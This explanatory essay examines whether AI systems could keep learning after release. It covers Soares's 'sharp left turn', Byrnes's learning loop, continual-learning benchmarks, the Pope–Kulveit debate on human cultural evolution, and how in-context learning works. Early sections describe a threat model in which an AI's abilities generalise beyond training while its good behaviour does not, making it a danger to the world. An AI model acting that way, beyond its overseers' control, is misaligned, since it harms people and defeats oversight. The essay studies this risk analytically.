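# Self-Directed Learning After Release: Could an AI System Grow Beyond Its Training?

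## What is claimed, and the terms it needs

Self-directed learning after release is a proposed way for an AI system to become more capable after its developers finish training it. The system would choose what to learn next, run experiments, keep notes on what worked, build tools and perhaps alter its own internals. Some writers on AI risk expect such a system to grow far beyond what its developers trained into it. Whether that is likely, and how fast it could happen, depends on where the system can store what it learns and how it can tell good ideas from bad ones.

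Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, do not learn this way by default. Training sets a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and the weights normally stay fixed afterwards. If an engineer spends an afternoon explaining a tangled codebase to a model, the model retains none of the explanation the next morning unless another program saved notes. By contrast, in an example from Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a group of mathematicians spends a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, and they retain it, although nobody gave them any new data.

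A model's *training distribution* is the range of data, tasks and situations on which its developers trained it. *Deployment* is the period in which people use the trained model, inside or outside the developer's company. During deployment, the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Everything it uses besides its weights must fit in this window, including its instructions, documents and the record of its work so far. Good material in the window can make a model much better at a task (*in-context learning*), but the improvement disappears when the window is cleared. A *scaffold* is an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, manages its context window and gives it tools, such as a way to run code. The model and scaffold together are an *agent*. Because a scaffold can save files to disk, an agent can keep information from one day to the next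 even if the weights never change.

### From generalising to learning

Much of this discussion began with a prediction that does not mention learning after release. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guessed that some team will eventually get an AI that generalises so well, and so far outside its training distribution, that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He thought this mastery could make the system a threat to the whole world more or less on its own. He called the moment a "sharp left turn", a name that also covers his expectation that the system's good behaviour would not carry over along with its abilities.

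Many readers took Soares to mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at making itself better. He rejects this reading in a footnote. He allows that recursive self-improvement is one way to get a sharp left turn, but he means intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", of a kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

That leaves the mechanism open. A model with fixed weights and no notes might do well far outside its training distribution because training gave it very general abilities. Or it might be unable to do a new task at first and then work out how. The difference matters in practice because a thorough enough test on release day could find the first kind of ability but not the second, which the system hasn't developed yet.

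Byrnes thinks the system works things out. In a reply to a commenter, he says he uses "sharp left turn" for the transition from having no open-ended autonomous learning to having it. "Autonomous" means that nobody outside supplies a bigger model or fresh training data, and "open-ended" means that the learning does not run out. He does not insist on "sharp" and would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run.

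### The learning loop

Byrnes breaks this kind of learning into a loop of three steps:

1. Generate ideas, or variations on existing ones.
2. Select the good ones.
3. Accumulate further ideas on top of those that survived.

In biological evolution, the loop consists of variation among organisms, selection of the variants that work better, and further variation on those variants. In science, researchers propose and pass on hypotheses, the community keeps those it judges true or useful, and the next generation starts from there. Byrnes thinks that technological invention and a single person's learning follow the same loop.

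A model that only generates can still be very useful if a person selects from its output and builds on it, which in Byrnes's view is how people mostly used such models when he wrote. Without that person, nonsense piles up. A model that accumulates its output but selects poorly may do even worse. In *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he considers a model that thinks for a while, writes up its conclusions and then trains on them. He expects it to lock in its mistakes, make further mistakes based on them, and get dumber over time.

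Selection can work in two ways. The system can test an idea externally, with an experiment, a proof checker or a game score, or it can judge for itself whether the idea is plausible and fits with everything else, which Byrnes calls *discernment*. Most human intellectual progress mixes the two, and his argument about the loop does not depend on how much of each is used.

Researchers who study open-ended systems started from a different point and reached something close to the first half of the loop. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) points out that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) can both vary data and assess which results are novel and interesting enough to explore further. These abilities provide generation and selection, but whether anything builds up depends on where the system keeps the results.

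Byrnes saw the same gap in the models available to the public in 2025. He acknowledged that they could spot a bad idea, since a model reasoning about a software bug would often stop and correct itself, but he complained that the correction did not last. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and scientists in a healthy field delete refuted ideas from their textbooks, but a model's correction was lost with the context window unless developers happened to train on it later.

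Part of that description is out of date. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work by a team with more than fifty domain experts, describes current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex as having built-in routines for saving memories and skills, with the agent choosing some of what to keep. So something does accumulate now, but it is much less clear that it accumulates the way mathematics does.

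### What counts as continual learning

The usual name for learning that persists after release is *continual learning*. Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, define it simply: an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. They list five places where the updates can go:

- the weights, for example through further training on records of the agent's own work;
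- the context window, if it stays open long enough to hold many earlier attempts;
- a *memory bank*, a store outside the model to which it writes and from which it later retrieves;
- the scaffold, for example a change in when the agent plans and when it acts;
- the tools, for example a small program that the agent writes once and calls from then on.

The *Continual Learning Exam* puts the same idea into one line:

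$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the weights at stage $n$, $s_n$ for whatever the agent retains outside the weights, and $e_n$ for the experience available to learn from. The update rule $U_n$ uses these to produce the next weights and retained state. In most current products the weights stay frozen, so only $s$ changes.

This is a low bar. An assistant that writes "prefers metric units" to a file and reads the file next week has cleared it, and Subramani and colleagues readily agree that early forms of continual learning already exist. They therefore add a second, graded notion. An agent is an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently from the updates, and does not lose old abilities in the process. (The severe form of that loss, when training on new material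 overwrites old skills, is *catastrophic forgetting*.)

The public argument over continual learning is about the effective kind. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

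The *Continual Learning Exam* consists of 120 tasks, each a sequence of five work assignments, or levels, in the same job. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on what it could have learned on earlier ones. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, with its weights frozen and a second try allowed after feedback. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall is a failure to learn. An agent can also fail a level because it was never good enough at the job, and one early failure keeps it from attempting the later levels.

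### Who directs the learning, and who designs it

Subramani and colleagues distinguish self-directed from self-designed learning by how much of the process the agent controls. Learning is self-directed if, for example, human engineers write a fixed update procedure that runs once every 24 hours, and the agent influences the result by seeking out tasks from which it expects to learn something. Human learning is similar, in that a person can decide to practise the violin but cannot edit the rules by which practice changes the brain. Learning becomes self-designed when the agent also takes over the procedure, for instance by noticing that it needs further training, constructing the data and the tests, and tuning the settings.

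The *Continual Learning Exam* offers a finer scale, with five cumulative tiers. In the first, preset rules determine what the agent learns from and what it keeps. In the second, the agent makes those decisions itself, within a familiar family of tasks and under goals that someone else has set. In the third, it can also do this in unfamiliar domains without a new human-written procedure for each. In the fourth, it designs its own investigations of a research problem that someone gives it, and in the fifth, it chooses the problems too. Byrnes's mathematicians belong in the fifth tier. The *Exam* places current products in the first, with signs of the second emerging.

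In autonomous learning, as Byrnes means it, the *same* system comes to know and do more, much as people today do things their ancestors could not, with roughly the same brains. This is easy to confuse with AI systems designing their successors, and Byrnes thought the commenter he was answering had done so. He replied that language models had been getting better because people kept giving them more layers, new data and new training methods. If AI systems took over that work, they would be doing what AI researchers do now, and the product would be a different and better model.

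The line blurs when an agent changes how it learns. In the notation above, ordinary learning changes $\theta$ or $s$ and leaves $U$ fixed. But an agent can also save a better procedure for checking its own work. That change in $s$ alters the effective $U$, so the next round of learning runs differently. The *Continual Learning Exam* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for retained changes of this sort, which improve how later improvements are made. Subramani and colleagues add that building better ways for agents to update themselves is already a sizeable part of AI research, so an AI that automates the research will probably design its own learning as well. Still, an agent could learn a great deal with a fixed $U$, and a company could automate the design of new models without any released model learning anything, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

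### Three things "beyond training" can mean

A report that an agent got better after release and now does things beyond its training can mean at least three things, and Soares and Byrnes are talking about only one of them.

The least dramatic is *elicitation*: the ability was in the trained model all along, and something drew it out. Before-and-after scores cannot rule this out. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a hidden ability and a missing one can produce exactly the same score at the start, and in both cases the score can rise with further training. They propose to measure how much the model had to absorb on the way up:

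$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The sum is the model's total prediction loss, in bits, on $n$ training answers, with each loss measured just before the model trained on that answer. The subtracted term is the total loss the finished model, $\theta^*$, would still have on $n$ fresh examples.

In a hypothetical example, two models start by guessing at random on yes-or-no questions, so each needs one bit for the first answer. After 100 questions, both need only 0.1 bit for a new one. The first model improved slowly and used 60 bits in total, so its excess description length is 60 − (100 × 0.1) = 50 bits. The second learned after a handful of questions and used 15 bits, so its excess is 5 bits. Their scores match at the start and at the end, but the second looks much more like a model that already had the ability and needed only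 a little training to use it.

The measure applies to training on examples with known answers, and there is no obvious way to compute it for a folder of notes. A cruder check for notes is to give the original model a better prompt or more attempts, without the notes. If it then does as well as the model with the notes, the notes drew out ability the model already had and added little.

A system can also gain *local knowledge*, such as the layout of one company's database or the habits of one client. This knowledge is new to the system, since prompting could not extract a table name that did not exist when training ended. To show that an agent has gained it, researchers need to test the agent on new tasks from the same setting, compare it with the same agent without what it saved, and check whether its performance changed in other settings.

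Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, ran much of this test on agents built around Gemini 3.6 Flash. The model's weights stayed frozen while the agents revised their own prompts, memories or code after each task. The kind of task changed every 50 tasks, and at each change the researchers tested the agents on held-out tasks of every kind, including those the agents had not yet reached. Averaged over four such sequences of tasks, agents using the three self-revision methods finished 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points above the agent they started from.

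In one stream of tasks, users first left out information that the agent needed, so the right move was to ask for it. Later they supplied everything, and needless questions lowered the score. GEPA, a method that rewrites a section of the agent's prompt, raised performance on the first kind of task by 15.5 points, but after 50 tasks of the second kind, 2.5 points of that gain remained. It is hard to call what the agent learned a new skill, because the underlying model could presumably ask questions all along and the revised prompt specified when to. The gain is perhaps part elicitation and part local knowledge.

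The sharp left turn requires *new general competence*, meaning that the system gets better at tasks unlike any it has practised. Chen and colleagues report a small, discouraging result on unfamiliar tasks. In another stream, GEPA's agent learned from two databases in turn, and after each one the researchers tested it on a third database that it had not yet worked with. Averaged over those two tests, it scored 3 points lower than the untouched agent. The test sets were small and only one model was tested, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But rules that an agent learns from one set of tasks can evidently hurt its performance on another.

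One success in an unfamiliar domain would not be enough either. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical paper on when a system can be credited with acquiring a representation, distinguishes the event of acquiring something from the capacity to acquire things of that kind. The event may have depended on help that is no longer available, or a larger system than the one being assessed may have done the acquiring. If engineers chose the data and discarded the bad results, the engineers and the model did the learning together, and the model may not be able to do it alone.

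Convincing evidence would therefore have to come from an agent that works without such help over many rounds. The agent would need to outperform its earlier version, with the same computing budget, in fields neither version had practised. Preferably, it would also learn each new field faster than the last. The gains would have to continue, because elicitation or local knowledge could equally well explain performance that improves for a week and then levels off.

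## What human history shows about learning without new brains

Humanity is the best-known example of continuing gains in ability. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by mastering fields that none of their ancestors had practised, and changes in the brain seem to explain little of the later progress. Writers who expect AI systems to grow beyond their training often have this example in mind, but they disagree about what caused the progress, and its implications for AI depend on the cause.

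Soares argues that humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocketry because brains that had evolved for other purposes were good enough. He expects an AI to master fields it wasn't trained in the same way. He reasons that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system pushed far enough ends up with general ability. He also thinks the change can be abrupt, as it was when humans built machines and sharply raised the airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity that life on Earth had achieved.

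Soares says he often hears the reply that the decisive step was the invention of culture, and that nothing arising inside an existing culture can repeat it. He declines to argue the point, and much of the later dispute is about it.

Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, emphasizes humans' ability to figure out how to do new things more than what they already know. He attributes this ability to a learning loop of generating, selecting and accumulating ideas. The loop works in any orderly subject, so the same scientific method served 17th-century physics and 21st-century biotechnology. He thinks an AI with the whole loop could surpass present knowledge, much as present knowledge surpasses ancient Egypt's.

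### How much the brain changed

The claim that all this happened with roughly the same brains needs a starting date, because the first toolmakers did not have our brains. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that the Oldowan, an early tradition of flaked stone tools, began 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago, long before our species existed. Brains changed enormously around that time and afterward. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, describe a fourfold expansion in brain volume over the seven million years of the hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives.

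The claim holds up better if it is confined to farming, writing and science, which all came after the human brain reached its modern size and shape. *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, which used scans of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossil skulls, found that brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago. Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) dates the modern rounded shape to between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) adds that brain function may have evolved along with shape.

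### Pope's explanation

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope accepts that humans leapt ahead but gives a cause that he thinks AI development lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it learned is lost when it dies. Natural selection slightly shifts the mix of genes in the species, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. Humans go through the same cycle, but they pass some of what they learn to the next generation through culture.

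He estimates how much difference this makes. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years:

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.2 \text{ billion updates}$$

Natural selection makes one update in the same 20 years. If only 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the culture, that still equals about 120,000 updates, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

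This estimate treats one brain update as worth one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks brain updates are probably worth more, but there is no obvious way to check their relative value or the figure of 1 in 10,000, and the answer is directly proportional to both. If only one part in a billion of the learning were passed on, culture would run at about the speed of evolution. Still, the estimate illustrates his idea that brains had been doing a vast amount of learning that did not last, so a species that could keep even a little of it would advance much faster without any sudden improvement in the brain.

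In Pope's view, AI developers have no such reserve to release because they don't discard learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, whereas copying evolution would mean starting a learner from scratch, letting it take billions of steps, deleting it, adjusting the design slightly and beginning again. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final run. He also points to a training method that used 10 to 40 times more compute on an inner learner than on the outer process that shaped it. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner part and got about the same performance.

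Developers do throw away some learning when they train each new model from scratch. But compute per model has grown so fast that the loss is small. If, for example, each model uses ten times as much compute as the one before, then all its predecessors together used

$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{1000} + \cdots = \frac{1}{9}$$

of what the new model uses, or about 11%. Recovering all of that would help a little, but it is nothing like a factor of 100,000.

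Pope therefore wants forecasters to stop citing evolution when predicting how AI will develop. He accepts that AI could still improve quickly by doing AI research or gathering its own training data, but he expects a smaller relative jump than humans got from culture.

### Did animals really lose what they learned?

In October 2023 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, called Pope's reading of evolutionary history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass things on without genes in many ways. Parents teach, young animals imitate, a mother's hormones affect her unborn offspring, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. Kulveit takes this as evidence that monkeys can already copy behaviour in great detail. He finds it odd that humans could still gain so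 much from escaping the genetic bottleneck if doing so was already so useful and common among animals.

He suggests that the important event may have been ideas beginning to spread and evolve in their own right. Once each person who holds an idea passes it on to more than one new person on average, culture becomes a second evolutionary search, which can discover things like fire, symbolic language and trade. Kulveit imagines a fantasy world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits gives a person a 50% fitness advantage. People there might be able to pass on far more than 128 bits and still lack the right ones. When somebody stumbles on them, the change is sudden, and nobody could have predicted it by measuring how much parents could teach their children.

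Pope replied that animals were already passing on as much as they could. If a mother can pass on only a fixed amount, each generation gets the same head start and nothing builds up. Human culture could pass on more and more, so the brain's fast learning began to add to the *rate* of progress.

This amended version fits the biology better than the original. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and other non-genetic inheritance and concluded that neither cumulative change nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. For example, humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). But in Morgan's account, as SciTechDaily reports it, animal cultures reach constraints that stop them, whereas human culture can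 keep going. Other researchers think animal traditions may persist but generally do not improve (*The transition from animal to human culture*). On either view, the little that animals pass on does not keep growing.

That still does not explain why the human channel did not fill up. The stone tool record suggests that the ability to hand down knowledge was not enough. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no break in the African Oldowan record long enough to infer that hominins had lost the knowledge of toolmaking. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) compared the complexity of toolmaking over that span with what seems achievable without cumulative culture, as estimated from other primates' tools and from toolmaking experiments. Hominin tools became significantly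 more complex than this baseline only after about 600,000 years ago.

So hominins may have passed on a craft for more than two million years without building much on it. But a continuous record could also mean that different groups kept reinventing tools this simple. If hominins did hand the craft down, their ability to pass on skills produced nothing like Pope's surge for most of that time.

### Whether a leap with a known cause is still evidence

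Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected mainly to Pope's inference. He argued that if civilisation had developed through millions of years of slow and steady gains, people would surely count that as a reason to expect the same from AI. The leap that actually occurred must therefore be some evidence against expecting slow and steady gains.

Pope answered with probabilities. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to leap ahead once they become capable enough. Then observing the human leap changes the odds of $G$ as follows:

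$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{human leap} \mid G)}{P(\text{human leap} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

If a leap would have been very unlikely without $G$, the fraction is large and the human case is strong evidence for $G$. Pope reads Soares as arguing this. Pope himself thinks that the loss of learning at death made a leap almost certain with or without $G$. On that view, the fraction is about 1 and the odds barely change.

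How far the odds should move depends on how much one trusts Pope's explanation. A forecaster might start by giving $G$ a 20% chance and think a human leap was certain if $G$ is true. If $G$ is false, she thinks the leap happens only if Pope's mechanism was sufficient by itself. If she is 80% sure the mechanism was sufficient, the fraction is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and her 20% rises to about 24%. If she is only 20% sure, the fraction is 5, and her 20% rises to about 56%.

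Mowshowitz is right that Pope overstates his case, because claiming "no evidence" would require complete confidence in an explanation that archaeology has not settled. But the evidence might be weak. Kulveit does not draw a confident forecast from the rise of culture either. He thinks nobody understands it well enough, so an analogy with it mostly carries that lack of understanding over to AI.

Mowshowitz also thought that Pope had reintroduced the human mechanism. To him, an AI that seeks out new training data seemed very similar to a human society that prepares lessons for its children. Pope granted a moderate similarity but saw no comparable untapped potential for such an AI to release. The same question arises for an agent that keeps notes, since it is preparing lessons for its own later sessions.

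### Selection and accumulation

Byrnes shares Pope's doubts about evolution as a model for AI, but argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that Pope explains how humans transmit ideas and leaves out how they select the good ones and build on them. Language models already take in ideas at something like human bandwidth, so if transmission caused the human leap, AI has already had its own. Pope thinks it has, because developers have already applied its lesson by not wasting what models learn. But if selection and accumulation caused the human leap, AI's could still be to come.

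Laboratory studies of culture partly support both men. In the experiments that *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews, chains of volunteers make things such as paper aeroplanes, and each volunteer learns from earlier ones. Improvement is more likely when they can teach or talk to each other, which is Pope's factor. But they don't need to understand why a design works as long as they copy the successful ones. So some selection is necessary, but it can be crude when success is easy to see. Success is harder to judge for a theory in economics than for a paper aeroplane, whose flight volunteers can measure.

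Selection and accumulation can also stop producing improvements. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) describes an experiment with pairs of homing pigeons in which a novice repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird. These pairs found better and better routes home and outperformed pairs whose members stayed the same. But no route can be shorter than a straight line, so the improvement had to stop.

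Derex thinks human culture keeps advancing because people keep finding new physical effects to use. Chimpanzees sharpen sticks into crude spears by biting them. They could refine the technique for generations, but biting crushes and dampens the fibres, which limits how sharp the point can get. A stone flake cuts the fibres cleanly, which allows further improvement. When better cutting no longer helps, hardening the point with heat allows more.

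An agent that keeps refining its instructions for a fixed set of tools could end up like the pigeons. To keep improving, it might have to find something new in the world. Pope similarly expects AI systems to struggle to extend their competence to a new field without data from it. Mathematics fits this account less well, because Byrnes's locked-in mathematicians need no new physical effects to make progress.

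### The story of Ev

Byrnes replaces the evolutionary analogy with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful algorithm for learning within a lifetime and innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it, then leaves it to run until she returns in 2025.

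Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI. Human learning within a lifetime stands for the AI's training, and human adults stand for trained AIs that never stop learning. Ev's long absence stands for a period in which AIs work things out without detailed human approval. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. The humans' design has not changed, but they have created situations that she never tested.

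In the story, Ev has also made other species and checked on each after 5,000 generations. When one of them surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate. Humans caused most of their own change, and they changed faster and more wildly than any other species she made.

Pope's objection does not apply here, because the story contains no slow genetic process for culture to overtake. Byrnes also denies that human progress was a one-time release of unused potential. He is confident that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked when she returned.

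The story has weaknesses as a guide to AI. Ev's humans have the whole learning loop from the start, but whether AI systems have it is what's in dispute. Ev also does not supervise her humans, and Byrnes agrees that close supervision by developers would make a big difference. The story doesn't suggest a particularly fast change either, since farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, after nearly nine-tenths of Ev's absence had passed.

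### Whether a model that restarts is like Pope's animals

Pope's argument against an unused reserve concerns training, but in learning during use, an ordinary language model does resemble the animals he describes. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and checking whether the model had retained the information. Without saved notes it would not, because the new chat starts from the same weights, much as a newborn animal starts with its species' genes but none of its parents' experience.

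The resemblance is only partial, because the weights already hold a great deal of human culture. A model without notes is more like a well-read adult who cannot form new memories. When a session ends, the model loses only what it learned during that session, and much of that, such as the cause of a bug in one company's software, may be useless elsewhere.

Developers can also recover some of the lost learning by passing it from one model to the next. A reader of Pope's essay asked whether chains of thought, the long working notes that models write while solving hard problems, revive the comparison with evolution. Another reader replied that developers can train a model on those notes, whereas natural selection cannot pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through genes.

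Persistent memory would let learning build up within a single release. How much that matters depends on whether saved lessons help the agent find further ones. A toy calculation shows why. Let $K_n$ be the number of useful lessons in an agent's memory after $n$ rounds of work:

$$K_{n+1} = (1-d)K_n + f(g + aK_n)$$

In each round, the agent discovers $g$ lessons unaided, plus $a$ more for every lesson already in memory. It saves a fraction $f$ of these discoveries, while a fraction $d$ of the old lessons go out of date or disappear. For a model that saves nothing, $f$ is zero.

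Suppose $g$ is 10, $f$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.05. If old lessons do not help the agent find new ones ($a = 0$), the memory levels off at 100 lessons. If $a$ is 0.08, it levels off at 500. If $a$ is 0.12, it never levels off, because old lessons lead to saved discoveries faster than the agent loses lessons ($fa = 0.06 > d$).

These invented numbers show how persistent memory could matter a great deal or hardly at all. An agent just below the threshold could cross it by saving slightly more or losing slightly less, with no change to the underlying model. That would be a real transition, and it would not require Pope's huge reserve. An agent far below the threshold would improve for a while and then stop, as animal cultures seem to do. Losses can be heavy with current methods. Chen and colleagues' agent, for example, lost most of its gain on one kind of task after working on another.

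Even above the threshold, there is no reason to expect Pope's factor of 100,000. That figure compares culture with natural selection, which is extremely slow. An agent's own learning would add to what developers already achieve through training, which is fast.

AI does have one large advantage over human culture, because its lessons are easy to copy. Every child has to relearn what earlier generations discovered, and *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* uses mathematical models to study how culture is held back as this relearning takes more time and effort. A company could copy one agent's lessons to thousands of others almost at once. It might lose some variety by doing so, since cumulative improvement in the experiments in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* was more likely in larger groups and in groups with only partial connections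 between members. How much effort copying saves also depends on where the lessons are stored. A copied agent has the lessons in its weights from the start, but it must find and read the relevant lessons in files in each new session, within a limited context window.

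## Learning within the context window

Everyone in the debate accepts that in-context learning happens. If a user shows a model three messages in an invented code along with their solutions, it will often decode a fourth. They disagree about how far this can go. A model with a long enough context window might be able to work through a new subject as a student does, in which case an agent might need little else to run Byrnes's learning loop. Or it might only be able to recombine what training already put into its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, which assumes something close to the first view.

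### How fixed weights can give changing behaviour

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called *attention* brings in information from earlier in the text. For every position, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then mixes the corresponding values:

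$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s$$

Here $v_s$ is the value at position $s$, and $a_{ts}$ is larger when the query at $t$ matches the key at $s$ more closely. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The weights determine how the model computes queries, keys and values, but the results depend on the text. The program stores the keys and values so that later tokens can use them. A simplified form of attention shows how this store can do part of the work of changed weights. Suppose $a_{ts}$ is just the product of the query $q_t$ and the key $k_s$. Then

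$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s (k_s^{\top} q_t) = \Big(\sum_{s \le t} v_s k_s^{\top}\Big) q_t = M_t\, q_t$$

$M_t$ is a grid of numbers that multiplies the model's input, just as a grid of weights would. Each token the model reads adds a term to $M_t$, so it acts as a temporary set of weights that comes from the text rather than from training. Real attention also keeps the $a_{ts}$ positive and makes them sum to one. This complicates the algebra, but the stored keys and values play a similar role.

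### Two theories of what the model is doing

One theory holds that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. Training exposes the model to a huge variety of documents, and the model comes to act as if it had a list of hypotheses about what kind of text it might be reading. The context then shifts the balance among them:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_h P(\text{next} \mid h, \text{context})\; P(h \mid \text{context})$$

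Suppose a model initially gives a 1% chance that a text follows some unusual rule, and each example is 20 times more likely if the text follows the rule than if it doesn't. Two examples raise the probability to about 80%, and a third raises it to about 99%. By the standard set earlier for "beyond training", this is elicitation, because the model already gave the rule some probability before it saw the examples. From outside, though, the model seems to have learned the rule from three examples.

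The theory also implies that if a hypothesis is not on the list, no amount of evidence will raise its probability. Byrnes gave this answer when a reader asked whether in-context learning might be just as general as training. He thinks that for a really new field, the truth lies far outside anything the trained model can represent as a hypothesis, however long the context. The reader had suggested that the limit might be gradual, with in-context learning working well for ideas close to familiar ones and steadily worse for more distant ones. In that case, developers could train the model on what it had learned so far and start again from there.

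The other theory is about mechanism. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can carry out a step of gradient descent, the procedure that developers use to adjust weights in training. Take a model that predicts $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$, and give it the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, gives

$$w = \eta \sum_s y_s x_s = \eta\,(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 10\eta$$

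With $\eta = 0.2$, $w$ is 2, and the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. Simplified attention can do the same calculation if the keys are the $x_s$, the values are the $\eta y_s$ and the query is 3. The sum is then $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 6$. The network's weights have not changed, but its output is the same as a freshly trained model's.

This proves that transformers *can* learn in this way, and small ones trained on such problems seem to do so. It is much weaker evidence about large language models. The best-known experiments used shallow networks with simplified attention on problems like the one above, and a sceptic in an online discussion of the work reasonably doubted that the result carries over to a model like GPT-4. The construction also needs one layer for each step of gradient descent, so a model with 60 layers could manage perhaps 60 steps in one pass,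 whereas training a network from scratch can take millions.

### Training a model to learn by trial and error

Recognising a pattern in examples is very different from experimenting, but two early DeepMind projects suggested that training can teach a system to experiment too.

Algorithm Distillation, published in 2022, trained a transformer to predict the next action in records of ordinary reinforcement learning programs learning a task. Since the actions improved over the course of each record, accurate prediction required the transformer to anticipate the improvement. One test used ten levers that gave rewards at different rates. The more rewarding levers were mostly odd-numbered in training and mostly even-numbered in the test. The transformer still moved towards the more rewarding levers during the test, with its weights frozen.

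DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, followed in 2023. It acted in a simulated three-dimensional world where hidden rules determined which objects would combine into new ones when they touched. The agent had several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones. Training rewarded it for its score, and it could score higher by using an early attempt to find out how the objects behaved. On new tasks from the same world, AdA improved within a few attempts, about as fast as human players.

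Byrnes dismisses most of the research that grew out of Algorithm Distillation. He says the researchers confuse learning *how to learn* from a teacher with learning the task from the teacher. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video-game boss's weak point can then beat the boss in five minutes, but is no better at finding weak points. He proposes training the imitator only on the early part of a teacher's history, before the teacher gets good, and testing whether the imitator keeps improving beyond the performance it was trained on.

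The commenter glazgogabgolab thought a later paper had already shown this, because in one of its graphs an imitator clearly outperformed the agent it had copied. Byrnes replied that the graph probably showed only the start of that agent's history, and that the imitator had trained on much more of it. The commenter checked and agreed. The commenter also pointed to OmniRL, which was trained on large numbers of automatically generated tasks and adapts to quite different tasks with its weights frozen. By the commenter's own account, though, it doesn't beat decent agents trained directly on those tasks.

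AdA had no teacher's learning curve to imitate, so the objection about teachers doesn't apply to it. It learned to explore because exploring raised its score, which makes it better evidence that a fixed network can experiment. But the world kept the same physics and the same kinds of hidden rule throughout. AdA had to find out which rules were in force, and the Bayesian theory describes that well. It never had to invent a concept that training had given it no reason to represent.

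### What Byrnes thinks is missing

In 2026 Byrnes argued that no amount of context can replace changes to the weights. He distinguishes keeping track of information, which a long context window helps with, from building knowledge. He says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert in some field, and no prompt would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

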